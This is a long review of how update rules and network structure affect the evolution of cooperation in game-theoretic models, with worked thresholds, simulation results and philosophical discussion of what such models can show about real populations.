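The theorem does not explain why σ differs between rules. One way to find out is to define a family of rules that includes the familiar ones, then vary one parameter at a time. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* describes such a family. An updating individual looks at s of its k neighbours, gives its own strategy weight θ, and divides the remaining weight equally among those s neighbours. It then adopts one of these strategies with probability proportional to weight times fitness. Death-birth updating has s = k and θ = 0, and pairwise comparison has s = 1 and θ = 1/2. Imitation has s = k and θ = 1/(k + 1), so the individual gives itself the same weight as each neighbour.

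For a large regular graph under weak selection, the formula for the threshold reduces to

b/c > k + (k − 1)ρ.

If all the strategies an individual consults have equal weight, ρ is the number of pairs made up of the individual and a neighbour, divided by the number of pairs of two neighbours. With four neighbours per individual, the thresholds are as follows.

| Neighbours consulted | Own strategy ignored | Own strategy counted equally |
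| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The game has no effect | Never favoured |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

Consulting a pair of neighbours favours cooperation because the two compete from two steps apart, as under death-birth updating. The table also shows that if individuals ignore their own success, the threshold is the same whether they consult two neighbours or all of them. If they take their own success into account, cooperation is favoured most when they consult as many neighbours as possible. In a small, dense population of 100 individuals with 40 neighbours each, cooperation is then impossible unless individuals consult at least five.

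This ordering of rules depends on the game. When individuals play public goods games with all their neighbours at once on a network with few triangles, cooperation does better if they rely more on their own success and consult fewer neighbours.

### Copying within and between groups

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, studied populations in which each individual belongs to k fixed groups of m members and plays one game in each. To update, an individual picks s of its groups at random, consults q members of each, and copies one of these peers with probability proportional to the peer's fitness. Under weak selection, s and q affect the outcome only through what they call information diversity (D), the probability that two randomly chosen consulted peers come from different groups.

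In a public goods game, the critical multiplication factor is

r* = (m/k)(k − 1 + 1/η),

where η is a number that rises with D. If everyone belongs to five groups of three, then η = 1 + 10D/(8 − 7D) and r* = 2.4 + 0.6/η. An individual that consults two peers in each of four groups has eight peers, who form 28 pairs. Four of these pairs come from the same group, so D = 24/28 = 6/7. This gives η = 37/7 and a threshold of 2.51. The same calculation for other rules gives the following.

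| Peers consulted | D | Critical r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two in one group | 0 | 3.00 |
| One, compared with oneself (pairwise comparison) | 0 | 3.00 |
| All ten, and oneself (imitation) | 8/11 | 2.57 |
| Two in each of four groups | 6/7 | 2.51 |
| All ten (death-birth) | 8/9 | 2.50 |
| One in each of five groups | 1 | 2.45 |
| One in each of two groups | 1 | 2.45 |

In a group of three, a contributor gets back r/3 times its contribution, so the dilemma ends at r = 3. The network therefore doesn't help contributors when players consult only one group. In the table, the thresholds in r for rules where players consult several groups are within 0.12 of each other, and no rule in the family can have a threshold below 2.45. Consulting one peer in each of two groups gives a threshold as low as any of them and slightly lower than consulting everybody.

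Lin and colleagues proved that the ranking by D holds for every social dilemma of this kind and for any size and number of groups. A rule with a higher D than another favours cooperation in all the games where the other does, and in some more. This is one of the few general results about update rules. The proof assumes weak selection and a large population in which everyone belongs to the same number of equally sized groups. It also relies on pair approximation, which neglects overlaps between groups. In simulations, the ranking also held on irregular networks, including one built from the membership of Senate committees, but it has not been proved for such networks.

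Networks are harder to rank than update rules. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that one network can favour cooperation more than another in some games but less in others. In their multiplayer version of Snowdrift, a group network can do worse than a well-mixed population when D is low and better when D is high.

D also fails to describe rules under which players judge whole groups. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared five rules on group networks. The rule in which players pick a random group and then copy a successful member never favours contributing while the dilemma lasts, which agrees with the result for D = 0. When players instead pick a successful group and then copy a random member, the threshold for contributing is much lower than under the other four rules. A defector earns more than the contributors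 in its own group, but this gives it no advantage when players copy members at random, and groups with many contributors attract more imitators.

### A shared exponent and different thresholds

Under strong selection, the universal result is that the share of cooperators on a lattice with random copying rules follows directed percolation as it shrinks near the threshold, but this does not determine where the threshold lies. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke measured both the exponent of this decline and the threshold for the Fermi rule with S = 0. Each player played its four neighbours and itself.

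| Noise in copying | T at which cooperators vanish | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (K = 0.1) | 1.847 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| High (K = 0.5) | 1.664 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |

Both exponents agree with the value for directed percolation in two dimensions, about 0.58, so halving the distance to the threshold removes about a third of the remaining cooperators, whatever the noise. But at T = 1.7, cooperators survive when noise is low and die out when it is high. With eight neighbours per player, the threshold at which they die out was below T = 1.4 at every noise level tested.

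The exponent is the same because, close to the threshold, only a few scattered colonies of cooperators remain. They drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish, as outbreaks of a disease do, and once the last cooperator is gone, copying cannot bring cooperation back. Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen conjectured that all systems with one kind of spreading agent and a single state they cannot leave share the same exponents, apart from some with special symmetries. The update rule and the number of neighbours determine how often colonies split and die, and so where the threshold lies, but they don't affect how the number of cooperators shrinks near it.

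The directed percolation class is broad. Szabó, Antal and colleagues, in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, found such transitions on lattices of one, two and three dimensions when players could also reciprocate. Randomness can even bring unconditional imitation, in which players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, into the class, although its own transition is abrupt. In *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, Saif and Gade (2009) added to this rule a fixed fraction of cooperators who defected spontaneously at each step, and the transition then had the exponents of directed percolation.

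### Why no simple law can cover every network

No known formula gives the outcome for every network under strong selection, and computer science gives strong reasons to doubt that one exists. A population of 100 individuals with two strategies can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and the standard exact method needs one equation for each. Under weak selection, one equation per pair of individuals is enough. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* describes this as a reduction from exponential to polynomial complexity.

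No comparable shortcut is likely to exist in general. Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Nowak (2015) showed in *The complexity of evolutionary games on graphs* that deciding whether a mutant has any chance of taking over is NP-complete, even if the residents never reproduce. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In the general case, both deciding this and approximating the chance are PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still. The same researchers concluded in *Computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* that no simple formula can exist for a mutant's fixation probability when fitness depends on the other individuals in a structured population.

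Mutants' chances of taking over are harder to estimate when fitness depends on a game. *Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) showed that if a mutant's fitness is fixed, then on any network with two-way links the mutants almost always take over or die out within a moderate number of steps, so one can estimate their chances by running the process many times. In a game such as Snowdrift, the two types can coexist for so long that a simulation would not finish in practice.

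These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network and every game, unless some widely held conjectures about computation are false. They don't rule out accurate laws for lattices or other restricted classes of networks, or regularities that hold on most networks people care about. Lattices increased cooperation in Stag Hunt under all the copying rules that Roca and colleagues studied, and this may be one such regularity, but the evidence comes from simulations rather than proof.

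## What can a network model tell us about a real population?

A researcher who studies one village or one bacterial colony needs a model of that population, not a formula for every network, and the hard part is choosing the model.

Suppose households in a village help each other at harvest. Each household has about four close contacts, and the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping is about five. These figures alone don't show that the network explains the cooperation. On a large regular network under weak selection, a ratio of five is enough to favour cooperation among households with four contacts under death-birth updating, but not under imitation or pairwise comparison. If the households really have six contacts, the ratio is too low under death-birth updating too.

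The researcher has only a rough count of contacts and does not know how villagers decide whether to help. Models that fit everything known about the village therefore give opposite predictions, so a result from one of them is not evidence about the village. The villagers do cooperate, but that is not a reason to pick the death-birth model, because kinship, reputation or repeated dealings could also explain it.

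Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez wrote at the end of *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that it "does not seem plausible to expect general laws" for a wide range of practical settings. A sound conclusion requires modelling the game, the update rule and the population structure of the particular case, which they called an enormous challenge.

The argument does not apply where plausible models make the same prediction. For example, under weak selection on any network, neither death-birth nor birth-death updating favours help that lowers the helper's payoff by more than it raises the recipient's. We can say this without knowing which of the two rules a population follows.

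### From "can" to "does"

In *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* (2013), the philosopher Eckhart Arnold examined what simulations of cooperation prove and criticised the tradition that began with Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. His distinctions about what simulations prove apply equally well to network models.

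A simulation proves that an outcome can follow from the model's assumptions, but the outcome may still be impossible in nature. It is a real possibility if researchers can measure the model's starting conditions and there is reason to believe that its unrealistic assumptions don't affect the result. Even then, something other than the model's mechanism may have caused the outcome in a given case.

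Arnold's example of a real possibility is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Households on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Segregation appears even if each household would be content with 30% of its neighbours being from its own group. A survey can measure such preferences, and the model's result hardly changes on a different grid. But racism or housing prices could still be the cause of segregation in a particular city.

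Nowak and May's lattice does worse on both tests. In Segovia-Martin's simulations, cooperation collapsed within a narrow range of T, so one would have to know T to within a few per cent to predict whether cooperation survives. Arnold reports that a 1997 survey of cooperation among animals found hardly any attempts to measure payoffs. The lattice fails the second test because its update rule is a simplifying assumption, and changing the rule changes the result.

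| Claim | What it takes to support it |
| --- | --- |
| Cooperation can persist because individuals meet only their neighbours | One model in which it does |
| It could persist this way in this population | Measurements of the network, payoffs and update rule that fall where the model gives cooperation |
| It persists here because of the network | All of this, and evidence that cooperation falls when the network changes and that other causes don't explain it |

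Most network models support only the first claim. The reshuffling treatments in the experiments with volunteers were attempts to test the third.

Arnold allows that a mere logical possibility is valuable if it is surprising, or if no other explanation is available. His example of the second is Gregor Mendel's pea crosses, which gave 3 green peas for every yellow one in the second generation, and a ratio of 9:3:3:1 when he followed two traits. A simple mechanism of inheritance yields exactly these ratios, and it is hard to think of another that does. Finding that 60% of people in a village help is much weaker evidence for any mechanism, since many mechanisms would produce that figure. Nowak and May's result did count as surprising in 1992, because it showed that cooperators need neither memory nor the ability to recognise relatives.

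### The case for simple models

Other philosophers think Arnold asks too much. Kevin Zollman reviewed Arnold's 2008 book *Explaining Altruism* and found its arguments unconvincing. According to Arnold, Zollman's criticism relied on the point that all models simplify, as a useful map must. Veit (2019), in *Modeling Morality*, argues that explanations come in degrees, that a model showing how moral behaviour could have evolved is better than an informal story to the same effect, and that several such models together can strengthen confidence in the explanation. Teaching material from the Cultural Evolution Society similarly describes a lattice model with unconditional imitation as extremely simplistic but a good place to start, provided that modellers remember what they left out.

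In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) replies that a model is too simple if it omits a factor that could change the answer to the question at hand. If a model covers only some of the causes, researchers must at least be able to separate the effects of those causes from the effects of the others. He adds that one model is enough to illustrate a mechanism, so illustration cannot justify dozens of variants.

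This last objection is weaker for networks than for Axelrod's tournaments. Besides illustrating the same mechanism again, the variants of Nowak and May's model showed that the mechanism's success in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on unconditional imitation, which nobody could have learned from the original model alone.

Veit's main example is *The Structural Evolution of Morality*, a 2007 book by the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander. Alexander says that evolutionary game theory can explain part of our morality only together with psychology and research on the limits of human reasoning. Veit thinks this concedes too much. But Alexander's caution seems right for cooperation on networks, because the outcome depends on the update rule, which is a claim about psychology.

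None of these models can show which physical or mental abilities cooperation requires. *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation* (2018) points out that simulated individuals can cooperate or defect from the start. Their success or failure may still show how cooperation persists.

### What agreement between models proves

Schelling's model passes the second of Arnold's tests through robustness analysis. Modellers replace its unrealistic assumptions with others, one after another. If the result stays the same, they infer that it would also hold under the real conditions. Arnold calls this inference non-demonstrative, meaning it makes the conclusion more credible without proving it.

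How much credibility a result gains from holding across several models depends on which assumptions the modellers vary. Lattices raised cooperation in Stag Hunt under every copying rule that Roca and colleagues tried, so the exact form of copying probably matters little there. But all those rules assume that individuals copy others, so the agreement among them doesn't test that assumption. Under best response, which involves no copying, a lattice can reduce cooperation in Stag Hunt.

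A second kind of robustness is against errors in measurement. Arnold (2006), in *The Dark Side of the Force*, requires a simulation's results to be stable within the uncertainty of its inputs. In one of his runs of Axelrod's game, raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 3.5 was enough to put the strategy that always cooperates ahead of the one that retaliates against defectors.

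D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) ask that explanations of this kind be both robust and representative. A result can be robust across many models that do not represent the population in question.

Alexander's encyclopedia article *Evolutionary game theory* gives the example of two people who each demand a share of a cake and get it if their demands add up to no more than the whole. Under the replicator equation, about 62% of starting points lead to a population that demands equal shares. If individuals tend to meet others who make the same demand, even with a correlation of only 0.2, equal division is almost certain. Alexander writes that what we can learn from this about the human sense of fairness depends on how accurately the equation describes the forces that acted on real people.

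### Plants and microbes: who dies, who fills the gap

For organisms that inherit their behaviour, the update rule describes births and deaths, which a biologist can observe. The biologist can narrow down the rule by asking what frees a place, where offspring land, and whether help changes reproduction or survival. The table applies these questions to some hypothetical plants and cells, assuming large regular networks and weak selection unless stated otherwise.

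| What happens | Closest rule | Is cooperation favoured? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants die at random, neighbours' seeds compete for the gap, and helped plants make more seeds | dB | If b/c > k |
| Helped plants live longer, and any neighbour's seed may fill a gap | Db | Never |
| Helped cells divide sooner, and the new cell displaces a random neighbour | Bd | Never |
| All cells divide equally often, and the new cell tends to displace a neighbour that received little help | bD | If b/c > k |
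| A dividing cell pushes a row of others along, and a random cell elsewhere dies | Shift | On a large ring, if b > c |

The first two rows could describe the same meadow. Selection on the network can favour help that lets a plant produce more seed, but not help that protects it from drought. Often help will do both. The conditions for the two rules then add up, as they do for Zukewich and colleagues' mixture, and b/c must exceed k/(1 − m), where m is the share of the effect on fitness that acts through survival. With four neighbours and m = 3/4, b/c must exceed 16.

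How far offspring travel can decide whether network reciprocity works, whatever the answers to the other two questions. If wind carries seeds far beyond the plants that help each other, neighbours are seldom relatives and clusters of cooperators don't form. A colony spreading into empty space fits none of the rows, because every update rule listed there pairs each birth with a death.

The order of birth and death matters even when individuals don't help each other. In *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating on graphs*, Allen, Sample and colleagues (2020) studied mutants whose fitness is fixed. On a star, a beneficial mutant is more likely to take over than in a well-mixed population under birth-death updating, but less likely under death-birth updating. For a mutant with a 10% advantage among 100 individuals, their formulas for death-birth updating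 give a 9.0% chance of taking over in a well-mixed population and 1.1% on a star, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage.

An experimenter could therefore test the update rule without measuring the costs and benefits of help. They could introduce a strain with a known growth advantage into patches arranged around a central one, and count how often it takes over. A few hundred repetitions would be enough to distinguish a 1% chance of takeover from a chance of 9% or more.

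### Villagers: what they can see and copy

When people learn a behaviour, there are no births or deaths to count, so the questions in the village are about what people know. Alexander's article describes a framework by the economist William Sandholm in which a learning rule converts what people know into the rate at which they switch from one behaviour to another. A behaviour's share of the population then changes at the rate people take it up minus the rate they drop it.

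If villagers can see who turns up to help but not what others gain, they cannot use any rule that depends on other people's payoffs. This excludes pairwise comparison, the replicator rule, unconditional imitation and death-birth updating as a form of learning. Villagers can still use conformity, best response and learning from their own results. Seeing a neighbour's full barn does not make the excluded rules usable unless villagers take the size of the harvest as a sign of how much people gain by helping.

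Best response also requires more of a villager, who has to work out what an untried behaviour would bring. Alexander makes a similar point about a rule under which people adopt any strategy that would have a higher payoff than the population's average. To follow it, they have to know every strategy and its payoff, including strategies that nobody uses. This rule can introduce a new behaviour, which imitation cannot. So if a household starts helping when no one it knows does, it cannot be relying on copying alone.

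In nearly all of the models, a player either cooperates with every neighbour or defects against every neighbour, so most of them may not apply to a population where people treat their neighbours differently. Villagers who help one household and refuse another can reciprocate directly, and cooperation may then not need clusters.

### Fitting a rule to choices

One way to reduce the uncertainty is therefore to measure both the update rule and the network. The data have to show whom each person deals with, how often, and whose behaviour they can observe, since the people they observe may not be the people they deal with. The way researchers collect the data can distort the network. A survey that lets people name at most five contacts can miss hubs, and Li and colleagues found that whether real contact networks seemed to help cooperation depended on the length of the time window.

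Researchers also need each person's choices in order and what that person knew before each one. A candidate rule gives a probability for every choice, and the product of these probabilities is the rule's likelihood. Researchers adjust the rule's free parameters, such as the share of random choices, to maximise this likelihood. Rules with more parameters fit more easily, so to compare rules fairly, researchers penalise extra parameters or test every rule on choices left out of the fitting.

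Two different rules can pass this test about equally well. Suppose some people defected last time, half of each person's neighbours cooperated, and each person's best-paid neighbour defected. Under unconditional imitation with 30% random choices, each has a 15% chance of cooperating next. Under the moody rule that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used, which ignores payoffs, the chance is 10%. If 12 out of 100 such people cooperate, the moody rule is only 1.2 times as likely as imitation to produce that result.

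When the best-paid neighbour is a cooperator, the probability of cooperating is 85% under imitation and still 10% under the moody rule, so a handful of these cases is enough to distinguish the two rules. Such cases are rare in a Prisoner's Dilemma because defectors usually earn the most. An experimenter can create them by choosing the payoffs and positions, but someone observing a village cannot.

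Pooling data from different people causes another error. If half the villagers help 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever anyone else does, then across the village people help in 68% of cases after helping last time and in 32% of cases after not helping. People then seem to base their choice on their own last action, although nobody is reacting to anything. Only long records of each individual can show whether people are reacting or simply differ in how often they help.

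Arnold describes the same problem in a well-known study of fish. Sticklebacks sometimes approach a predator in pairs, apparently to inspect it. In 1987 Manfred Milinski used a mirror to simulate a partner and found that a fish stopped advancing when its reflection stayed behind. He took this as evidence that the fish reciprocate. But a fish might also stop because approaching alone is more dangerous. Ten years later, Milinski and Geoffrey Parker concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the behaviour was even cooperative.

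If every update rule that fits the data leads to the same outcome on the measured network, we can predict that outcome without knowing which rule is correct. This was the case for the three rules fitted to the groups of 16 students. The prediction holds only for payoffs close to those in the data, however, because people may change their rule when the payoffs change.

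## Can evolution itself select the update rule and the network?

Fitting an update rule requires long records of what people knew and chose, which don't exist for most populations. Cardillo and colleagues instead proposed letting individuals pass on their update rule as well as their strategy, so that the rules compete and a modeller can drop those that die out.

In an earlier study, *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Moyano and Sánchez (2008) explained that the case for network reciprocity becomes stronger if the rules that survive a contest between update rules support cooperation. If only rules that do not support cooperation survive, it is hard to argue that networks promote it.

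### Learning rules as inherited traits

The idea that evolution can select a learning rule is older than Nowak and May's lattice. In 1981 the biologist C. B. Harley asked which learning rule natural selection would leave in a population of animals that play the same game many times. Tracy and Seaman (1995), in *Properties of Evolutionarily Stable Learning Rules*, describe such an animal as playing two games at once, one against its opponents and one between learning rules. A learning rule is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once everyone uses it.

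Harley approximated the stable rule with the "relative payoff sum", which Dridi and Lehmann (2014) write out in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*. The animal adds up its past payoffs from each action, giving older payoffs less weight, and chooses actions in proportion to these sums. If the sums are 6 for one feeding place and 2 for another, it goes to the first 75% of the time. Harley had tested this approximation only by simulation, but Tracy and Seaman proved that it leads to the same long-run behaviour as the stable rules, in which the animal's choices match the payoffs it gets from each action.

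Harley's model did not include a network, and which learning rule wins can depend on which rules compete. In *A Numerical Analysis of the Evolutionary Stability of Learning Rules*, individuals repeatedly meet new partners in one of four games. Reinforcement learning, the family that includes Harley's approximation, was unstable in almost all cases, while belief learning, in which players estimate what others will do and respond to that estimate, was stable in almost all.

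Kirchkamp (1998) moved the contest to a network in *Simultaneous Evolution of Learning Rules and Strategies*, which appeared in a journal the following year. In the main simulations, 2,500 players occupied a 50-by-50 lattice whose opposite edges joined. From time to time, a player compared itself with one random neighbour and switched to the neighbour's strategy with probability

a₀ + a₁ × (own payoff) + a₂ × (neighbour's payoff),

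cut off at 0 and 1. The three numbers were the player's learning rule. With a₁ large and negative and a₂ equally large and positive, the player always copies a neighbour that did better. About once every 4,000 periods, each player revised the three numbers. It looked at the rules and payoffs of everyone up to two cells away, fitted a curve relating rules to payoffs, and adopted the rule at the top of the curve. The game changed every 2,000 periods so that players had to keep learning.

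The share of players whose rules gave more weight to their own payoff than to a neighbour's rose from half at the start to 96% in the long run. Kirchkamp calls this unequal weighting "suspicion". His explanation is that a neighbour's strategy may succeed because of people the player never meets. When players interacted over longer distances, the two weights became more equal.

Suspicious players cooperated less. Under evolved rules, a majority of players cooperated in 10.2% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 30.3% when everyone copied a neighbour that did better. Even the cooperation that remained may not have come from clusters, because players could use strategies with memory, such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move.

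### Copying the rule along with the strategy

Moyano and Sánchez used a simpler model in which a player that copies a neighbour's strategy also copies its update rule, as if the neighbour's offspring had replaced the player. Their 10,000 players played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma (S = 0) on a square lattice, each with four neighbours. They tested the rules in pairs, drawn from unconditional imitation, the replicator rule and the version of the Moran-like rule that leaves out the player's own strategy.

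Letting update rules evolve can reverse the outcome. In one run with T = 1.2, 12% of the players started as imitators and the rest used the Moran-like rule. When players kept their rules for life, cooperators died out within about 300 generations. When rules could spread, the imitators replaced everyone else, and about three quarters of the population ended up cooperating.

Across all three contests, the replicator rule generally beat unconditional imitation, which generally beat the Moran-like rule. By Moyano and Sánchez's own test, this weakens the case for network reciprocity on the square lattice, because cooperators die out there at any T above 1 if everyone uses the replicator rule. Mixed populations usually cooperated less than populations of imitators alone, and when rules were fixed, even 1% of replicator players considerably reduced cooperation among imitators.

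Moyano and Sánchez traced the ranking to how often each rule makes its users change. A Moran-like player copies some neighbour at nearly every update, even one with a lower payoff, so it keeps its rule only if that neighbour shares it. A replicator player copies only a neighbour with a higher payoff, often with a small probability.

To test this explanation, they made Moran-like players update less often. Against normal replicator players at T = 1.2, Moran-like players still lost when they updated every 10 generations but won when they updated every 100. Speed is not the whole explanation, because when slow imitators competed with normal imitators, the normal ones survived at every value of T.

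Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009) found a more hopeful result in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*. Their players all used the Fermi rule but differed in its noise K, the inverse of the strength of selection. A player compared itself with a random neighbour, then copied the neighbour's strategy and K independently, with the same probability for each.

On the square lattice, one value of K took over. On lattices of more than 200 by 200 players, this value did not depend on the starting arrangement. It was close but not equal to the value that gives the most cooperation. Szabó and colleagues concluded that selection among rules benefits the whole population.

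The result holds only if at least some of the initial rules can sustain cooperation at the given T. Otherwise everyone ends up defecting and earning nothing, and the rules drift at random. The result also depends on the network. On the kagome lattice, where players again have four neighbours each but are linked in triangles, selection favoured the least noisy rule when T was above about 1.18. At T = 1.17, either of two rules could win, depending on which values of K were present at the start.

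Selection therefore favoured a rule that helped cooperation when the candidate rules differed only in noise, but one that harmed it when the candidates were different types of rule.

### Three rules on three networks

Cardillo and colleagues extended Moyano and Sánchez's contests to irregular networks of 5,000 players with an average degree of six. Nodes joined one at a time, and each created the same number of links. Each link went to a random node with probability α, and otherwise to a node chosen by Barabási and Albert's method. The network is random when α = 1, scale-free when α = 0, and in between when α = 0.5.

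Players again played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, summed their payoffs over neighbours, updated all at once, and copied strategy and rule together. Half the players cooperated at the start. The researchers varied T from 1 to 2 and the initial share of one rule from 0 to 1, both in steps of 0.025. They ran each simulation for 4,000 rounds, averaged the results over the next 100, and repeated every setting 100 times.

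| Contest | Random network | Scale-free network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicator against Moran-like | Replicator takes over | Replicator takes over |
| Unconditional imitation against Moran-like | Imitators cooperate, Moran-like players defect | The same division, unless imitators start above about 60% and T is large, when they take over |
| Replicator against unconditional imitation | Replicator mostly prevails, but imitators survive around T = 1.3 | Replicator takes over at high T, and some imitators survive at lower T |

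In the first contest, which gave the clearest result, the replicator rule eliminated the Moran-like rule on all three networks, at every T and from any initial share above zero. Cooperation then depended only on how well replicator players cooperate on each network. They cooperated up to about T = 1.2 on the random network and over a much wider range of T on the scale-free network.

In the second contest, Cardillo and colleagues found that the random network always ended up divided into cooperating imitators and defecting Moran-like players. They attribute the cooperation to clusters, which imitators can maintain. To explain the defectors, they note that a defecting imitator copies only a neighbour that earns strictly more, whereas a Moran-like defector can copy an imitator that earns the same or less. This difference alone would turn Moran-like defectors into imitators, so something else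 must keep the defectors Moran-like.

Mixing imitators with Moran-like players lowered cooperation on the random network, compared with a population of imitators alone. On the scale-free network, mixing raised cooperation if between about 40% and 80% of players started as imitators. In the upper part of that range, the Moran-like players eventually disappeared, so a rule can change the final level of cooperation even if no players use it by the end.

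Imitators and replicator players also did better together on the scale-free network. Imitators alone cooperate less there than replicator players alone, but in mixed populations cooperation rose with the initial share of imitators. On the less unequal networks, the surviving imitators cooperated and the replicator players around them defected.

### What the contests select for

Cardillo and colleagues concluded that the replicator rule is by far the most likely of the three to evolve. Even if this is right, a modeller who adopts the rule still has to know the network, because the rule eliminates cooperators on the square lattice and supports them on a scale-free network. In the other two contests, the modeller also has to know the payoffs and how common each rule was at the start.

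The design of the contests also favours some rules over others. If players can lose their rule only by copying someone, a rule that rarely leads to copying has an advantage unrelated to how well its users do in the game. Cardillo and colleagues suggest adding best response to the competition, but under their scheme it would be certain to survive. A best-response player copies nobody, so it can never lose its rule, and players who copy it become best-response players too.

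Copying the rule along with the strategy is itself an update rule, and the modeller has assumed it. If we need evolution to explain how players choose strategies, we also need something to explain how they choose rules, and so on without end. Kirchkamp acknowledged this by titling the relevant part of the paper "Exogenous Dynamics that Select Learning Rules". The assumption differs between studies. Kirchkamp's players fit a curve, Szabó and colleagues' players copy strategy and rule in separate draws, and Cardillo and colleagues' players copy both at once.

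The regress would not matter if different ways of choosing rules led to the same winner. Kirchkamp and Karl Schlag tried two alternatives. In one, players moved only part of the way towards the best estimated rule, and in the other they copied successful neighbours. Suspicion evolved under both. Cardillo and colleagues did not make a comparable check, and Moyano and Sánchez's results with slowed-down players show that the winner can change easily.

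The other reply is that offspring inherit everything from their parent, so for genes there is no further rule to choose. This works for Harley's animals, whose learning rule is itself a trait, but less well for birth and death. Whether a neighbour's seed fills a gap depends mostly on what kills plants and where seeds land, and little on the dead plant's genes.

The contests also cover a narrow range of rules and games. Moyano and Sánchez, like Cardillo and colleagues, tested only pairs of rules in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. Moyano and Sánchez noticed that a few players with a third rule can restart a population that has stopped changing and take it to a completely different state. Cardillo and colleagues expect their results to hold for games close to the weak Prisoner's Dilemma but make no prediction for Stag Hunt. People play many different games and may use the same rule in all of them,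 as Kirchkamp's players did. None of these contests included conformity or the moody rule that fits people's choices in experiments.

### Rules that live side by side

More recent studies have brought in best response and other games, and they make a single winner look less likely.

In *Imitate or innovate*, Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018) let imitation under the Fermi rule compete with best response on a square lattice. In a separate step, players could adopt a neighbour's rule, with a probability that rose with the neighbour's payoff advantage. Best-response players could therefore lose their rule through imitation, even though they never imitated when choosing a strategy.

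In Snowdrift, imitation won when T was close to 1 and best response won at higher T. Best response arranges the lattice in a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors. At S = 0.8, a cooperator in this pattern earns 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and a defector earns 4T. When T is 1.15, the average payoff is 3.9, slightly below the 4 that each player earns in a block of cooperators. When T is 1.9, it is 5.4.

Best response takes more thought than imitation, so Danku and colleagues also subtracted 0.1 from the payoffs of players who used it. At S = 0.8, the winner changed three times as T rose: imitation won at T = 1.15, best response at 1.45, imitation at 1.7 and best response again at 1.9. A modeller who used this contest to choose a rule would need to know T quite precisely.

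Imitation was generally more successful in Stag Hunt, where best response cannot form a checkerboard. In one example, cooperating imitators surrounded a region of defecting best-response players. Defectors at the border first adopted the imitation rule because the cooperators earned more, then used it to copy cooperation, so the defecting region shrank. Danku and colleagues left out the Prisoner's Dilemma because almost everyone ends up defecting there when both rules are present.

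An update rule that loses out to another may still harm cooperation. In *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, Amaral and Javarone (2017) mixed imitators with innovators, who change strategy without copying anyone. Near the payoffs at which cooperation collapses, the innovators destroyed clusters of cooperators that imitators would have kept. According to *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023), populations that mix imitators with best-response players may fluctuate forever.

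Results depend on how update rules are mixed, as well as on which rules are present. In *Dynamic-sensitive cooperation in the presence of multiple strategy updating rules*, Szolnoki and Danku (2018) combined death-birth updating with the Fermi rule on a square lattice in two ways. In one version, every update followed the death-birth rule with probability q and the Fermi rule otherwise. In the other, a share q of the players always followed the death-birth rule and the rest always followed the Fermi rule. The two versions gave very different results for the same q.

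Even a small q could raise cooperation when the rule varied from update to update, but cooperation survived only at high q when the rule varied from player to player. An isolated death-birth player is surrounded by imitators, who soon all defect, so only defectors compete for its place. Death-birth players avoid this only if they are common enough to form connected regions across the lattice, which requires about 59% of players if they are placed at random.

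Szolnoki and Danku also let players differ in how readily they imitate. If every player is a slow learner who imitates with a tenth of the usual probability, but death-birth events stay as frequent as before, the effective share of death-birth events at q = 0.2 rises from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%. In a simulation with T = 1.3 and q = 0.2, all the fast learners ended up defecting, while cooperators survived among the slow learners. The slow learners then took over the lattice.

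Selection does not always favor the traits under which cooperation does best. In another version, players differed in how strongly they influenced others. Influential players took over, although populations of less influential players cooperated more.

A result from economics suggests that letting rules evolve can determine the outcome, which is what a modeller wants to know, even when it doesn't determine which rule survives. *Evolving Rules* (2025) describes a 2002 model by Juang in which random pairs play a coordination game, which rewards players for matching their partner's choice. If players keep their rules, the long-run outcome depends on how many imitate and how many play best response. If they can adopt other rules in use, everyone ends up at the equilibrium with the highest payoff, but either rule may survive. The players have no fixed neighbours, so the model does not show that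 the same happens on a network.

### Networks that change during the game

Selection can act on the network too. Perc and Szolnoki (2009) trace this line of research to work by Zimmermann and co-workers in 2001 and by Ebel and Bornholdt in 2002. Their review, *Coevolutionary games*, covers players who make and break links, networks that gain members, and players who move.

Breaking links can help cooperators. In 2006 Jorge Pacheco, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak analysed populations in which links change much faster than strategies. Each kind of pair is then linked for a certain share of the time, so one can multiply its payoffs by that share. Suppose that in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators are linked 90% of the time, but a cooperator and a defector only 50%. Two cooperators then earn 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 each, while a defector earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from a cooperator, who loses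 0.5.

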